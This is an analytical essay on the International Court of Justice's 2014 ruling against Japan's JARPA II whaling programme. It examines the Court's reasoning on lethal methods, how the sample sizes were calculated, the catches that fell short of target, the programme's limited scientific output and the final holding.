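The International Court of Justice found "no basis to conclude that the use of lethal methods is *per se* unreasonable" in JARPA II. Both sides agreed that researchers could not feasibly examine organs and stomach contents by non-lethal methods, so those methods were not feasible for at least some of the data Japan wanted. The experts disagreed about whether ear plugs are reliable and stomach contents worth examining, but the judges considered this a matter of scientific opinion and did not take a side.

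The Fisheries Agency of Japan later stressed this part of the ruling in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, when it presented NEWREP-A. The emphasis is fair, but the finding is narrow. A programme may kill some whales if some data require dead whales, but it doesn't follow that every measurement requires a carcass or that the programme needs to kill 850 whales.

### The analysis Japan could not produce

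The Court then asked how far Japan had considered killing fewer whales and relying more on non-lethal methods. JARPA II roughly doubled JARPA's target for minke whales and added two species. The judges gave three reasons why the plan should have included some analysis of the alternatives.

1. Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to the Commission's requests that governments consider non-lethal methods.
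2. Japan said that it did not kill more whales than it considered necessary. It described this restraint as scientific policy and denied that the treaty required it. Even so, a government cannot know that it is killing no more than necessary unless it has worked out what is necessary.
3. Australia's experts had described great advances in non-lethal techniques over the previous 20 years. The Court thought it "stands to reason" that a plan for extensive killing would need to examine whether they could help.

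None of the scientists who designed JARPA II gave evidence. During the hearings, one of the judges asked Japan what analysis of non-lethal methods it had done before setting each year's sample sizes, and how that analysis had affected them. Japan referred the Court to two documents.

Japan said the section of the JARPA II plan headed "Necessity of Lethal Methods" was based on an annex to the Scientific Committee's 1997 interim review of JARPA. The annex, which Japan had not submitted to the Court, was a single page written eight years before the plan. It summarised Committee members' opposing views on whether researchers had to kill whales to study stock structure. The section of the plan is two short paragraphs long and mentions no feasibility study or technique developed since 1997.

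The page Japan relied on was about stock structure, which was an odd choice because stock structure was its third objective and Japan called killing indispensable for the first two. To study stock structure, Japan planned to use samples from whales it was already killing for those two objectives, along with biopsies from blue, fin and humpback whales. Even a thorough study of stock structure would not have addressed whether the first two objectives required killing.

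The other document was an unpublished paper on JARPA that Japan gave the Scientific Committee in 2007, when JARPA II was already under way. The paper listed in summary form which biological quantities required dead whales to measure and which did not, but it included no analysis and did not refer to JARPA II's objectives.

The Court found no evidence of any study of whether non-lethal methods were feasible or practicable, either when Japan set the sample sizes or in later years when it kept them. It also found no evidence that Japan had considered combining a smaller kill with more non-lethal sampling. Such a study might have examined pregnancy testing, for example. If Gales was right about biopsies, researchers could have tested many living females for pregnancy and killed only as many whales as they needed to determine ages and examine organs. Mangel had complained that Japan asserted the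 need to kill whales without demonstrating it. The evidence before the Court supported that complaint, regardless of who was right about the biology.

### Recovering the cost

The 2007 paper further hurt Japan's case. It called non-lethal methods "impractical, cost ineffective and prohibitively expensive". It added that whale research is costly and that lethal methods were more desirable because they "could recover the cost for research". It gave no figures for the cost of either approach.

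Cost is a legitimate reason for choosing one method over another, and a real comparison might have helped Japan, though its result isn't obvious. Gales thought that biopsies would probably cost less, since they require no factory ship. Walløe thought that a large biopsy programme would be prohibitively expensive without income from whale meat. His argument counts the income from killing whales in favour of killing them, which comes close to what the Court forbids, since its rule on funding doesn't allow a government to kill extra whales to pay for research.

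The judges said the paper "suggests a preference for lethal sampling" because killing provides a source of funds, but they did not find that Japan had killed whales for money. There is some tension between their giving the paper little weight as an analysis, partly because it was about JARPA, and their treating its remark about money as relevant to JARPA II. But Japan has little ground to object, because it had put the paper forward in answer to a question about JARPA II.

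### A duty to consider, not a duty to use

The Court had already rejected the stricter duty that Australia and New Zealand wanted, under which researchers could kill whales only as a last resort. Here it required only that a government give due regard to requests to assess non-lethal alternatives.

Under the stricter duty, the judges would have had to resolve disputes between Walløe and Gales over whether biopsies can reliably detect pregnancy and whether food intake can be estimated as well from body size as from stomach contents. To apply the weaker duty, they only had to ask Japan for its analysis and read what it sent. *The laws of whaling*, from the Australian Antarctic Division, quotes Gales praising the Court's reliance on reasonableness as "an ideal model" for disputes of this kind, although that approach left most of his disagreements with Walløe unsettled.

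Japan could probably have met the weaker duty without much trouble. Walløe's statement covers shooting distances, tag failures, the limits of faecal and biopsy samples, and the reasons for wanting to know the whales' ages. If Japan's scientists had written something similar in 2005, and explained how it affected their sample sizes, the judges would have had little reason to object on this point, even if Gales had the stronger scientific argument. But Walløe wrote his statement for the litigation, in April 2013, so it could not show what Japan had considered when it designed the programme.

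The Court found the missing analysis "difficult to reconcile" with Japan's duty of due regard and its assurance that it killed only as many whales as it needed. The Court did not hold that this omission was enough by itself to put JARPA II outside Article VIII. Japan still had to explain how it had arrived at the number of whales it said it needed.

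## How the sample sizes were set

The International Court of Justice had accepted that some of the data required killing whales, so it next considered how many Japan needed to kill. It again limited its own role, asking only whether the evidence showed the sample sizes to be reasonable for the programme's stated objectives. It said it could not decide whether one research period, or one rate of change to look for, was scientifically better than another.

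### From a research question to a number

From Japan's documents the judges pieced together the procedure that its scientists had followed:

1. Decide what information the objectives call for. Japan called each such quantity a research item; examples are the pregnancy rate, the age at sexual maturity and feeding patterns.
2. Choose a way to get it, such as collecting ear plugs to find out whales' ages.
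3. If that means killing whales, calculate how many are needed for various combinations of accuracy, size of change and length of study.
4. Pick one of the calculated numbers, or a range of them, for each research item.
5. Pick one overall number for the species, given that the items call for different numbers.

The disputes about whether to collect ear plugs and stomachs belong to steps 1 and 2, and the Court dealt with them when it considered lethal methods. The parties disagreed little about the calculations in step 3. Australia did not challenge the equation Japan used, and both sides accepted that any research team has to choose how small a change it wants to detect and how long it will wait. They disagreed about steps 4 and 5, where Japan's scientists chose from the numbers they had calculated. Checking the arithmetic could not settle that disagreement, because the arithmetic would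 be correct whether the scientists chose their values honestly or to reach a total they already had in mind.

### The pregnancy table

The Court used one research item as its example, the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. Japan's scientists had calculated how many whales they would need each year to detect a steady fall in this share. The figures depend on the starting share, the speed of the fall and the length of the study.

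| Length of study | Share pregnant at start | Fall of 1 point a year | 1.5 points | 2 points | 2.5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 80% | 2,544 | 1,089 | 591 | 369 | 249 |
| Six years | 90% | 1,617 | 663 | 348 | 210 | 138 |
| Twelve years | 80% | 312 | 132 | 72 | 45 | 30 |
| Twelve years | 90% | 213 | 87 | 45 | 27 | 18 |

The scientists assumed a starting share of 90 per cent and wanted to detect a fall of 1 to 1.5 points a year within six years. They therefore recommended a sample of between 663 and 1,617 whales a year. They would have needed only 348 to detect a fall of 2 points a year, fewer than JARPA's target of 400. Allowing twelve years to detect a fall of 1.5 points a year would have reduced the sample to 87.

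The longer study also kills far fewer whales in total. Taking 663 whales a year for six years comes to 3,978, while taking 87 a year for twelve years comes to 1,044. However, the longer study takes twice as long to produce an answer. That delay could matter if the whales were in trouble, so there can be good reasons for choosing the shorter study, but those reasons have to be stated.

### Why the numbers move so much

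Statisticians have standard methods for calculations of this kind. Boveng and Bengtson, discussing annual monitoring, refer to one that Nam published in 1987 for proportions. A simpler approximation, though not the equation in Japan's plan, is enough to illustrate why small choices matter so much.

Suppose researchers carry out several surveys and examine the same number of mature females in each. Every survey gives an estimate of the share that are pregnant, and chance makes each estimate a little wrong. The researchers fit a straight line through the estimates and ask whether it slopes. To be fairly sure of noticing a real slope, they need about this many animals per survey:

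n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (b² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of mature females examined in each survey.
- z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, in which researchers wrongly announce a trend one time in twenty when there is none.
- z₂ sets the power, or the chance of noticing a trend that is really there. It is 1.28 for a power of 90 per cent.
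- p is the average share of mature females that are pregnant over the whole study, so p(1 − p) measures how much chance scatters the results.
- b is the change in that share per year. A fall of 1.5 points is 0.015 (the minus sign disappears when b is squared).
- t is the year of each survey and t̄ is the average of those years. Σ means that the squared differences between them are added up.

JARPA II's ships were to cover the western and eastern parts of the research area in alternate seasons, so six years would give three surveys of each part, two years apart. With surveys in years 0, 2 and 4, the average year is 2 and the squared differences add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. A share that starts at 90 per cent and falls by 1.5 points a year averages 87 per cent over the three surveys. The formula then gives:

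(1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ (0.015² × 8) ≈ 660

That is very close to Japan's 663, but the match doesn't hold elsewhere in the table. For a fall of 1 point a year the formula gives about 1,390, against Japan's 1,617, and for 2 points it gives about 395, against 348. Even the match at 663 is probably a coincidence, because the formula counts only mature females, whereas Japan's table gives the number of whales to be killed, and a random catch also includes males and young animals. Every figure in the table is a multiple of three, so the scientists may have calculated how many mature females they needed and then assumed that these would make up a third of the catch. In that case they must have accepted a higher risk of error than the one used in the illustration.

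The formula is more useful for showing how the numbers scale. Because b is squared, looking for a trend half as steep takes about four times as many whales. NOAA, the American ocean agency, gives a version of the same rule in a technical memorandum on sampling mixed stocks, where halving the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) means quadrupling the sample. The length of the study matters even more. Three surveys two years apart give a sum of 8, while six give 70, so doubling the length of the study cuts the number of whales needed per survey to between a seventh and a ninth. In Japan's table, the number falls from 663 to 87.

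A scientist can therefore get almost any sample size from a correct equation by adjusting the trend and the period. Every power calculation allows this, so journals and funding bodies expect researchers to explain why they chose their values.

### How Japan arrived at 850

For minke whales, Japan's scientists made a calculation for each of six research items. The Government of Japan summarised the results in its plan:

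| Research item | What the sample had to detect | Minke whales a year |
|---|---|---|
| Age at sexual maturity | A shift of 0.1 years of age per year | 1,288 |
| Pregnancy rate | A fall of 1 to 1.5 points a year | 663 to 1,617 |
| Blubber thickness | A change of 0.5 millimetres a year | 818 to 971 |
| Effects of pollutants | Conditions found in 10 per cent of whales | 864 |
| Mixing between two stocks | A change as large as one seen in 1996/97 | about 900 |
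| Population trend from DNA | Enough matches between fathers and foetuses | at least 800 to 1,000 |

To study stock mixing, the scientists needed about 300 whales from the sector where two stocks overlap. About a third of the whales in each year's research area were there, so a random catch would have to total about 900 to include enough from that sector.

The DNA method was new. Researchers test each foetus found in a dead female and look for its father among the other whales killed. The fewer fathers they find, the larger the population is likely to be. In Norway, scientists had tested 288 mothers and foetuses against a register of 3,301 whales and found five possible fathers. They estimated that there were 38,400 males, a figure Japan's planners called imprecise.

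Most of the calculated sizes were between 800 and 1,000. The planners wrote that more than 800 would be desirable and chose 850. They added the 10 per cent allowance because the number of whales along the ships' planned routes varies from year to year. Japan told the Court that a sample of 850 would give reasonable accuracy on most research items without harming the stocks.

This is an understandable compromise, although 850 is below the plan's own figure for three of the six items. The allowance covers the gap for pollutants and stock mixing, although it does not cover age at sexual maturity, which required 1,288 whales and which the planners described as a key to understanding trends in minke numbers. The judges later criticised a similar gap for fin and humpback whales, but not for minkes.

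Age at maturity was also the item the planners had explained best. During the years of commercial whaling, the age at which minke whales matured had fallen by about 0.2 years each year. This decline had stopped, and the planners wanted to know when it would reverse. They thought a reversal would begin slowly, so they chose to look for a shift of 0.1 years. The reasoning is sensible, but detecting a smaller shift requires more whales. Under the inverse-square rule, looking for a shift of 0.2 years would have required only about 320.

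For blubber thickness, the planners used a rate of change of 0.5 millimetres a year, which they said had been observed in the past. The paper that Walløe co-wrote estimated that blubber thinned by about 0.2 millimetres a year during JARPA. If that is right, detecting the real trend in six years would take about six times as many whales as planned. So the planners' choice of values did not always increase the sample size. A more realistic rate for blubber would have required a sample far too large to use, and the planners would have had to lengthen the study or find another measure.

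### Twice the whales for much the same research

Japan said it doubled JARPA's minke target and added fin and humpback whales because JARPA II had "different and more sophisticated" objectives. JARPA was designed to estimate biological quantities once, whereas JARPA II would track changes in them and model competition among whale species. Japan also cited growing concern about climate change.

The judges compared the plans for JARPA and JARPA II and found more overlap than difference. Both programmes studied the role of minke whales in the ecosystem, collected the same kinds of samples to follow population trends and feeding, and looked at stock structure and environmental change. When defending its use of lethal methods, Japan told the Court that JARPA II's research items and methods were "basically the same" as JARPA's, so the case for killing whales in the old programme also covered the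 new one. That was hard to reconcile with its argument that differences between the programmes justified killing twice as many whales.

But Japan's argument was stronger than the Court allowed. Two studies can take identical measurements and still need different numbers of animals, because detecting a slow trend generally takes more data than making a single estimate. The planners wrote that they had calculated the sample sizes to detect changes over time. They did not show that a trend too slow for JARPA's sample to reveal would have mattered to the ecosystem model. If Japan had kept to 440 minke whales a year, the maximum in JARPA's last season, the slowest trend it could reliably detect would have been about 1.4 times as steep as with 850. Perhaps that loss of precision would have been too great for the model, but the plan does not discuss it.

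Mangel testified that a smaller catch would have given nearly the same accuracy, and that a wider margin of error might be acceptable, depending on the hypothesis. The Court noted that Japan did not refute him. Whether his first claim is true depends on what counts as "nearly", but the second is hard to dispute. Japan itself later chose an annual sample of 333 for its next programme, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Stock Status of Whales*.

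The timing also counted against Japan, which had started JARPA II before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. Japan explained that waiting would have left a gap of one or two years in its data. Such a gap does harm a monitoring programme, since a missing survey weakens any estimate of a trend. But avoiding it would justify continuing the old programme for a year or two, not doubling it. The judges asked why Japan could not have limited itself to 440 minke whales during the two trial seasons. In the first of those seasons, its ships killed 853 minke whales and ten fin whales.

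According to the plan, the full number was to be taken at once for a practical reason: the trial seasons were meant to show whether the sampling procedures would work with a larger sample. That would be a good reason if the larger sample were already justified, but it does not explain why Japan had to test the procedures before other scientists had reported on what the previous 18 seasons had achieved.

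On its web page *JARPAII*, the Institute of Cetacean Research says it took the Committee's final review of JARPA into account "to a greater or lesser extent" in developing the new programme's objectives. This is hard to accept, because Japan had set out the objectives and targets in its plan 21 months before the review workshop and had changed neither by the time of the judgment.

The Court concluded that Japan's weak explanations for the timing supported the view that the sample sizes and launch date "were not driven by strictly scientific considerations". It found that they also gave weight to Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a break, as it had done with JARPA.

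### Fifty fin whales and fifty humpbacks

For the two larger species, Japan based the sample sizes on only two research items, the pregnancy rate and the age at sexual maturity. The plan does not explain why two were enough here when minke whales needed six. The Government of Japan gave these figures, all for a study lasting twelve years:

| | Fin whales a year | Humpback whales a year |
|---|---|---|
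| Needed for pregnancy rate | 55 to 107 | 41 to 181 |
| Needed for age at sexual maturity | 131 | 131 |
| Target chosen | 50 | 50 |

There were hardly any data on the age at which humpback whales mature, so the planners used the figure for fin whales. They then wrote that, considering these results, they had decided on a sample size of 50 for each species.

The Court concentrated on the gap between 131 and 50. Japan had called age at sexual maturity essential to the programme, and its scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 whales a year of each species to detect the change they were looking for. The planners may have decided to accept less accuracy or to look for a larger change, but the plan does not indicate which, and Japan did not explain it in court. The judges understated the problem for fin whales, because 50 is also below the lowest figure for the pregnancy rate.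 Fifty satisfies only one fin whale figure in the plan, a general recommendation of 20 to 50 samples for DNA analysis, which researchers can do with biopsies.

A government can fail the objective-design test by killing too few whales as well as too many. If a sample of 50 whales a year is too small to answer the research question, killing them has no scientific benefit to justify it.

The judges may have gone slightly too far in concluding that the samples were "too small to produce statistically useful results". By the scaling rules, a sample of 50 whales a year could reveal a shift in the age at maturity as small as about 0.16 years per year over twelve years, or 0.1 over about seventeen. Either result might have been of some use. The stronger criticism is that Japan set a sample target that fell short of its own published standard by more than half, and gave no reason.

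Walløe, Japan's expert, had other objections to the fin whale proposal, which he called "not very well conceived". Most of the fin whale population lives north of the research area, and JARPA II's ships could handle only the smaller animals. A sample limited to the smaller whales in one part of the population's range is not random, however large it is. This undercut the contrast Japan had drawn between its random sampling and commercial whaling. According to Andrew Darby, who reported on the hearing for the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Walløe said he had never liked the inclusion of fin whales.

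### Six years for minkes and twelve for the others

The planners used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales. They wrote that six years would have been preferable for all three because the programme was to be reviewed every six years. However, they said the shorter period would have required large samples of the two bigger species, and they called the longer one a "precautionary approach". At the hearings, Japan added that a shorter period was unnecessary for fin and humpback whales because nobody was yet considering the Revised Management Procedure for them.

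Japan justified the large minke sample by the need to model competition among whale species. It is reasonable to be more cautious with species that are still recovering, but under the plan, the first review would take place after six years, when the minke data would be ready and the data on their competitors only half collected. The judges found it hard to see how anyone could meaningfully review the ecosystem research at that point. They also thought the mismatch cast doubt on how central that research was.

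As the Court observed, Japan did not explain how the two periods fitted together. It could have argued that modellers often combine data of uneven quality, and that an early version of the model could have used provisional figures for the larger whales.

Japan did offer several reasons for the six-year period itself:

- In its written defence, it said that it needed at least three data points from each part of the research area, because two points are too few to establish a trend. Surveys in alternate years would take six years to provide them.
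- It also wanted to detect changes as promptly as possible.
- At the hearings, it said that the period matched the Scientific Committee's six-yearly review of JARPA II, and then withdrew this explanation.
- It finally said that the period matched the review period under the Revised Management Procedure.

Walløe gave the same reason as Japan's final one, but he also described the use of six years to calculate sample sizes as "arbitrary".

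The reasons are compatible, but the need for three data points rules out only studies shorter than six years. A twelve-year study would provide six points and a much better estimate of the trend. Only the wish for prompt results and the two review cycles count against a longer study, and the plan does not estimate how much harm a delay would do.

The Court found it "problematic" that the plan gave no reason for using a six-year period for minke whales and that Japan had not explained the choice consistently afterwards. It said it had no basis for finding six years unreasonable. The choice between six and twelve years has a large effect on the total, because it changes the sample size for the pregnancy rate by a factor of more than seven.

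### The charge of working backwards

Australia argued that Japan had started with a sample of about 850 minke whales because it needed that many for funding and commercial reasons. Japan's scientists, Australia said, had then "retro-fitted" the research by choosing a period and a rate of change for each item that would produce a sample of about that size. Other choices would have produced far smaller samples, and the plan generally did not explain why the scientists had passed them over. Mangel also complained that for each item "a range is given and then a particular number is picked without any explanation".

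Japan replied that its scientists had used carefully chosen values and a standard formula, and had considered the effect on whale stocks. It said they had followed the Scientific Committee's norms and that the Committee had never expressed any specific concern about JARPA II's sample size. Using a standard formula does little to answer Australia's complaint, which was about the values put into it. The Committee's silence gives Japan some support, but the Committee generally does not adopt its majority's view, so it could have had many reasons for saying nothing.

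Walløe's testimony on the sample sizes only partly helped Japan. He said that the minke sample seemed to be of the right magnitude according to his own calculations, but those calculations were not before the Court. According to Darby, Walløe told Australia's counsel, Justin Gleeson, that he did not really know how Japan's scientists had calculated the sample sizes, and that his own figures were probably "in my desk back in Norway". He also conceded that the Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, so the experts on both sides agreed on that point.

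Walløe also said he had the impression that "funding considerations" had influenced the sample sizes, and that he saw nothing wrong with this. Many scientists would agree, because budgets affect the size of almost every study. But a tight budget usually makes a study smaller, whereas researchers who sell the animals they kill have a reason to make it larger when they need money. The Court's rule on funding forbids enlarging a study for that reason. The judges recorded Walløe's remark but did not base a finding on it.

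The evidence that Japan worked backwards from a chosen sample size is circumstantial, and some of it counts against the charge. The charge is supported by the fact that unrelated questions about blubber, pollutants, paternity and stock mixing all turned out to require roughly 800 to 1,000 whales. Japan had also originally proposed taking 825 minke whales a year under JARPA. The Court mentioned that figure without drawing any conclusion from it. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it is curious that two programmes with supposedly different objectives began with almost the same number.

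The calculated sample sizes did not all come out near 850, which is evidence against the charge that Japan worked backwards from that number. Someone free to adjust the values would probably not have left age at maturity at 1,288, which makes the final target look too small. Researchers also commonly start from the sample they can obtain and work out the smallest effect it would reveal. That is working backwards too, but it is not dishonest if they say so and the effect is worth finding. Japan could not easily have presented its calculation this way, because it would have had to explain why 850 was the number it could obtain.

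The Court also considered a statement that the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency made to a parliamentary subcommittee in October 2012. He said that people prize minke meat for its flavour and aroma when they eat it raw, and that the Antarctic research programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court used the statement to answer one of Japan's arguments, that commercial whalers pursue valuable species while research whalers also take species of little or no value. It did not treat the statement as proof of Japan's motive. Since JARPA II's catch was almost entirely minke, a prized species, the distinction did not show that the programme was research.

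### What the missing explanations proved

The International Court of Justice said that Japan's lack of transparency about the sample sizes does not necessarily mean that the scientists' decisions lacked a scientific justification. The scientists might have had good reasons and failed to write them down.

The question was whether Japan had "demonstrated a reasonable basis" for its sample sizes. The Court said the evidence should let a reader understand why the chosen size is reasonable compared with others that would mean killing far fewer whales. The judges found such reasoning for one item, the age at which minke whales mature, but not for the other five. This is a little harsh, because the plan does indicate where several of the values came from, such as a past rate of change in blubber or the expected frequency of disease. But those sources don't explain why the research needs to detect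 a change of a particular size, or why it has to do so within six years.

The Court said that the absence of these reasons "lends support" to Australia's contention that a total fixed in advance had dictated the research period and the rate of change, "rather than the other way around". It did not find that Japan had actually set the total first, and the objective-design test did not require such a finding.

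A short explanation could have been adequate. For the pregnancy rate, Japan's scientists could have shown that a fall of 1.5 points a year would change their ecosystem model's predictions, that a fall of 2 points would be too late a warning, and that waiting twelve years would leave managers without information they needed. Without such reasons, the Court could see that 663 followed from the chosen values but not why the scientists had chosen them.

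Better reasons for each item could not have cured the other weakness in the minke sample. Japan had justified taking more minke whales than under JARPA by its plan to study the ecosystem and competition among species. That plan relied on data from fin and humpback whales, but by Japan's own figures the samples of both were too small for one of the two items used to set them. The Court therefore found it difficult to see how those objectives could provide a reasonable basis for killing 850 minke whales a year.

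The judges concluded that the evidence for all three species provided "scant analysis and justification" for the decisions behind the overall sample sizes. This raised concerns about the programme's design, but before ruling they still had to consider the whaling itself, in which Japan had missed its targets in most seasons.

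## Catches, duration, output and the ruling

JARPA II met its target for minke whales in only one of its first eight seasons. The International Whaling Commission lists these catches, which include a few whales that crews killed but lost:

| Season | Minke whales | Share of the 850 target | Fin whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 856 | 101% | 10 |
| 2006/07 | 508 | 60% | 3 |
| 2007/08 | 551 | 65% | 0 |
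| 2008/09 | 680 | 80% | 1 |
| 2009/10 | 507 | 60% | 1 |
| 2010/11 | 171 | 20% | 2 |
| 2011/12 | 266 | 31% | 1 |
| 2012/13 | 103 | 12% | 0 |

The Court's figures are slightly lower for some seasons: 853 in the first, 505 in the second and 170 in 2010/11. On average, Japan killed about 450 minke whales a season, little more than half its target. From 2007/08 the plan also called for 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a season, or 300 of each by 2012/13, but over those six seasons Japan killed five fin whales and no humpbacks.

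### Why the catches fell short

Japan said it had spared the humpbacks because the chair of the Commission asked it to. It blamed the fin whale shortfall on sabotage by anti-whaling groups, particularly the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, and on its factory ship, the *Nisshin Maru*, which could not haul larger whales on board. For minke whales it cited sabotage again and a fire on the *Nisshin Maru* in 2006/07. It described ramming and bottles of acid in February 2009. It said another ship was boarded a year later and was out of the fleet for the rest of the season as a result, and that there was more harassment in 2012/13.

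Australia accepted the account of the humpbacks but pointed out that the decision was political, not scientific. It argued that the fleet made shorter trips and killed fewer minkes because Japanese demand for whale meat had fallen. It also cited press reports in which Japanese officials said that the research could be done with a smaller catch than the plan described.

Neither sabotage nor a steady fall in demand fits the timing of the minke catches very well. The catch had already dropped by about two fifths in 2006/07, two seasons before the first incident Japan described. It then rose in 2008/09, the season of the ramming, to its highest level after the first year. Sabotage is more plausible as a cause of the very low catches after 2010.

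Some later evidence supports Japan on this point. *Response to the 'Panel Report of the JARPAII Special Permit Review Workshop'*, by Pastene, Watanabe and other scientists involved in the programme, reports that Japan suspended its krill and oceanographic surveys from 2009/10 because activists had attacked the survey vessel. Those surveys produce no meat, so weak demand for meat is a less obvious reason for stopping them, although lower income from meat could also have reduced the budget.

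The International Court of Justice concluded that no single reason explained the gap between target and actual catches. It thought sabotage had plausibly reduced some minke catches but could not tell by how much. Japan had not said how badly the fire damaged the ship or how long the ship was out of action. The court attributed the fin whale shortfall at least partly to Japan's choice of vessels.

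The judges were more interested in how Japan responded to the shortfall in its catches. Year after year, its permits repeated the same objectives and targets, including a target of 50 humpbacks, which Japan had decided not to hunt. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), Judge Greenwood, who voted with the majority, thought nobody should criticise Japan for sparing humpbacks or killing few fin whales. He objected that Japan showed no sign of having adapted its sample sizes to the new circumstances.

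### Too many whales or too few

If a catch of about 450 minke whales a year was enough for the research, the target of 850 was too high. If it was not enough, the programme was failing to collect the data it needed, and Japan should have changed the objectives, the methods or the timetable.

Japan answered that the smaller catches were still useful. It said that reaching the required samples would probably take several more years, and that a smaller sample could also give viable results over a longer period or with less accuracy, though it might delay the discovery of important changes.

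This is statistically correct, and the formula for detecting a trend (in the discussion of sample sizes above) shows how much two more years would reduce the number of whales needed. Three surveys two years apart give a sum of squared differences of 8. A fourth survey raises the sum to 20, because years 0, 2, 4 and 6 average 3, and 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The number of whales needed per survey then falls to 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent, of the original number. So a trend that takes 850 whales a year to detect in six years would take about 340 a year in eight, and the total kill would fall from 5,100 to 2,720.

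This calculation applies only to research items that look for a steady trend, and Japan's actual catches were too uneven to fit it exactly. Still, it suggests that the smaller catches were useful. It also makes the original target harder to defend, since two more years of research could have spared almost half the whales. The Court reasoned similarly, but without a calculation. Japan had never explained why it needed its results in six years or at that level of accuracy, so its willingness to accept slower or less accurate results raised further doubts about the target of 850.

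A target can be missed without having been too high. A medical team that loses half its funding may run a smaller trial with wider margins of error, though its original plan may still have been right. Japan could have made this argument if its research plan had said what the extra precision was for.

The other half of the dilemma concerned the model of competition among whale species. According to the plan, the model needed data from killed whales of all three species, and Japan used this objective to justify taking more minke whales than under JARPA. Australia asked how anyone could build such a model from dead minke whales alone, and called the goal "illusory". Japan replied that data it had collected non-lethally on fin and humpback whales could improve existing ecosystem models.

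That reply kept the model viable but weakened the case for killing whales. The Court observed that if non-lethal methods could achieve the objective, there was no strict scientific necessity to use lethal ones. Greenwood added that Japan had not told the Court why methods that worked for the larger species would not work for minke whales. At least part of the answer was that minke whales are harder to tag and approach, and that Japan wanted to know their ages. But that would not explain why the plan had called for killing 50 whales of each larger species a year.

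### Duration, publications and partners

The Court dealt much more briefly with three further elements. The first was JARPA II's lack of an end date. Japan pointed to a clause in Article VIII that describes continuous collection and analysis of biological data as indispensable to managing whale fisheries. Australia replied that the programme was designed to keep whaling going until the moratorium ended, and that nobody can properly assess a programme with no date for meeting its objectives.

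The Court said only that a "time frame with intermediary targets", a phrase from Annex P, would have been more appropriate. This mild wording seems right because long-term monitoring often has no natural end, Japan had planned a review every six years, and Annex P did not exist when Japan's scientists wrote the plan.

The Court called JARPA II's scientific output "limited". By then Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and it could point to two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Neither paper addressed the programme's objectives. One used data from seven minke whales and the other from two, all caught during the trial seasons. Japan also listed three conference presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee. Six of those eight were reports on the voyages, one evaluated the trial seasons, and the last was about identifying blue whales from photographs, which requires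 no killing.

Japan argued that it was too early to judge because the first periodic review had not yet taken place. It also said the Scientific Committee had recognised the value of Japan's genetic and age data. The Court accepted that the main results would follow the six-year and twelve-year research periods, but noted that the first six-year phase had ended in 2010/11.

The expert review of JARPA II took place in Tokyo in February 2014, seven months after the hearings and a month before the judgment. The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Expert Workshop to Review the Japanese JARPA II* (2015) records that Japan's scientists submitted 38 papers, so much of the work was in progress when the Court heard the case. Pastene and colleagues explain that Japan lost most of its ovary samples after the 2011 tsunami. Crews had recorded on board whether each female's ovaries showed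 marks of ovulation, but nobody had yet counted the marks in the JARPA II samples.

The reviewers agreed that JARPA and JARPA II had considerably increased knowledge of how whale stocks divide within the research area. But they found that the work on ecosystem models, which Japan had used to justify the larger catch, was still preliminary. The population trends in one model did not fit the data well, and the reviewers suggested starting again with only minke and humpback whales. They wrote that, without considerably more effort, it was not possible to say whether the programme could meet its objectives.

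They also questioned whether whales were competing for scarce krill. They estimated that minke and fin whales together might eat about 6 per cent of the standing stock of krill each year in one part of the research area. Pastene and colleagues replied that consumption should be compared with the krill produced in a year, which would put the share at roughly 25 to 40 per cent. They added that they had only ever treated competition as one plausible hypothesis. JARPA II did contribute to the question, but after six seasons the scientists still disagreed about something as basic as how to measure the whales' share of the krill.

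The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) lists far more papers. It covers all three Antarctic programmes since 1987 and includes unpublished documents, so the length of the list is a poor guide to what JARPA II achieved.

The last element was co-operation with other researchers. Gales had testified that JARPA II worked "in complete isolation" from other research on the Antarctic ecosystem. When a judge asked about this, Japan cited work with other Japanese institutes, but its evidence related to the earlier programme, JARPA. Walløe said that international co-operation would be difficult "for personal and political reasons", because scientists disagree about killing whales. He conceded that Japan could work more closely with domestic institutes.

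His explanation is believable and limits what isolation can prove about a programme's purpose, but it doesn't cover everything. The 2014 reviewers noted that Japan's own plan had promised active co-operation with international organisations on ocean surveys, and that this co-operation had not happened. The Court said it would have expected some further evidence of co-operation from a programme about the Antarctic environment.

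### A conclusion without weights

The Court based its conclusion on the evidence "taken as a whole". It started with the design: the overlap with JARPA, the inadequate samples of the larger whales, the unexplained minke target, and signs that a far smaller sample could have worked. The evidence also suggested that Japan had paid little attention to non-lethal methods and that funding considerations, "rather than strictly scientific criteria", had played a role in the design. The point about funding went a little further than the Court's earlier remarks about money, but the judges did not say how large a role funding had played.

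The Court next cited the missed targets and Japan's failure to revise its objectives or methods in response. Finally, it listed the time frame, the output and the lack of co-operation as other aspects that "cast doubt" on the programme. It then held that the evidence did not establish that JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, so the permits fell outside Article VIII.

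The judges did not weigh the elements against one another or say how many failings are too many. The judgment therefore leaves unclear whether JARPA II would have passed with twenty good papers, or whether a programme with well-explained samples and no papers would fail. The Court stated outright that the target sample sizes were not reasonable but said that the weaker elements only cast doubt, so the sample sizes probably decided the case and the rest made the judges more confident. Judging the evidence as a whole suits a case with many failings, but it gives a government little guidance on which of them it must correct.

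Media coverage often garbled the ruling. Simmonds (2014), in *Landmark Ruling on Whaling from the International Court of Justice*, described the media commentary as copious and confusing. On the day of the judgment, UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported that Japan had run its programme for "logistical and political considerations, rather than scientific research".

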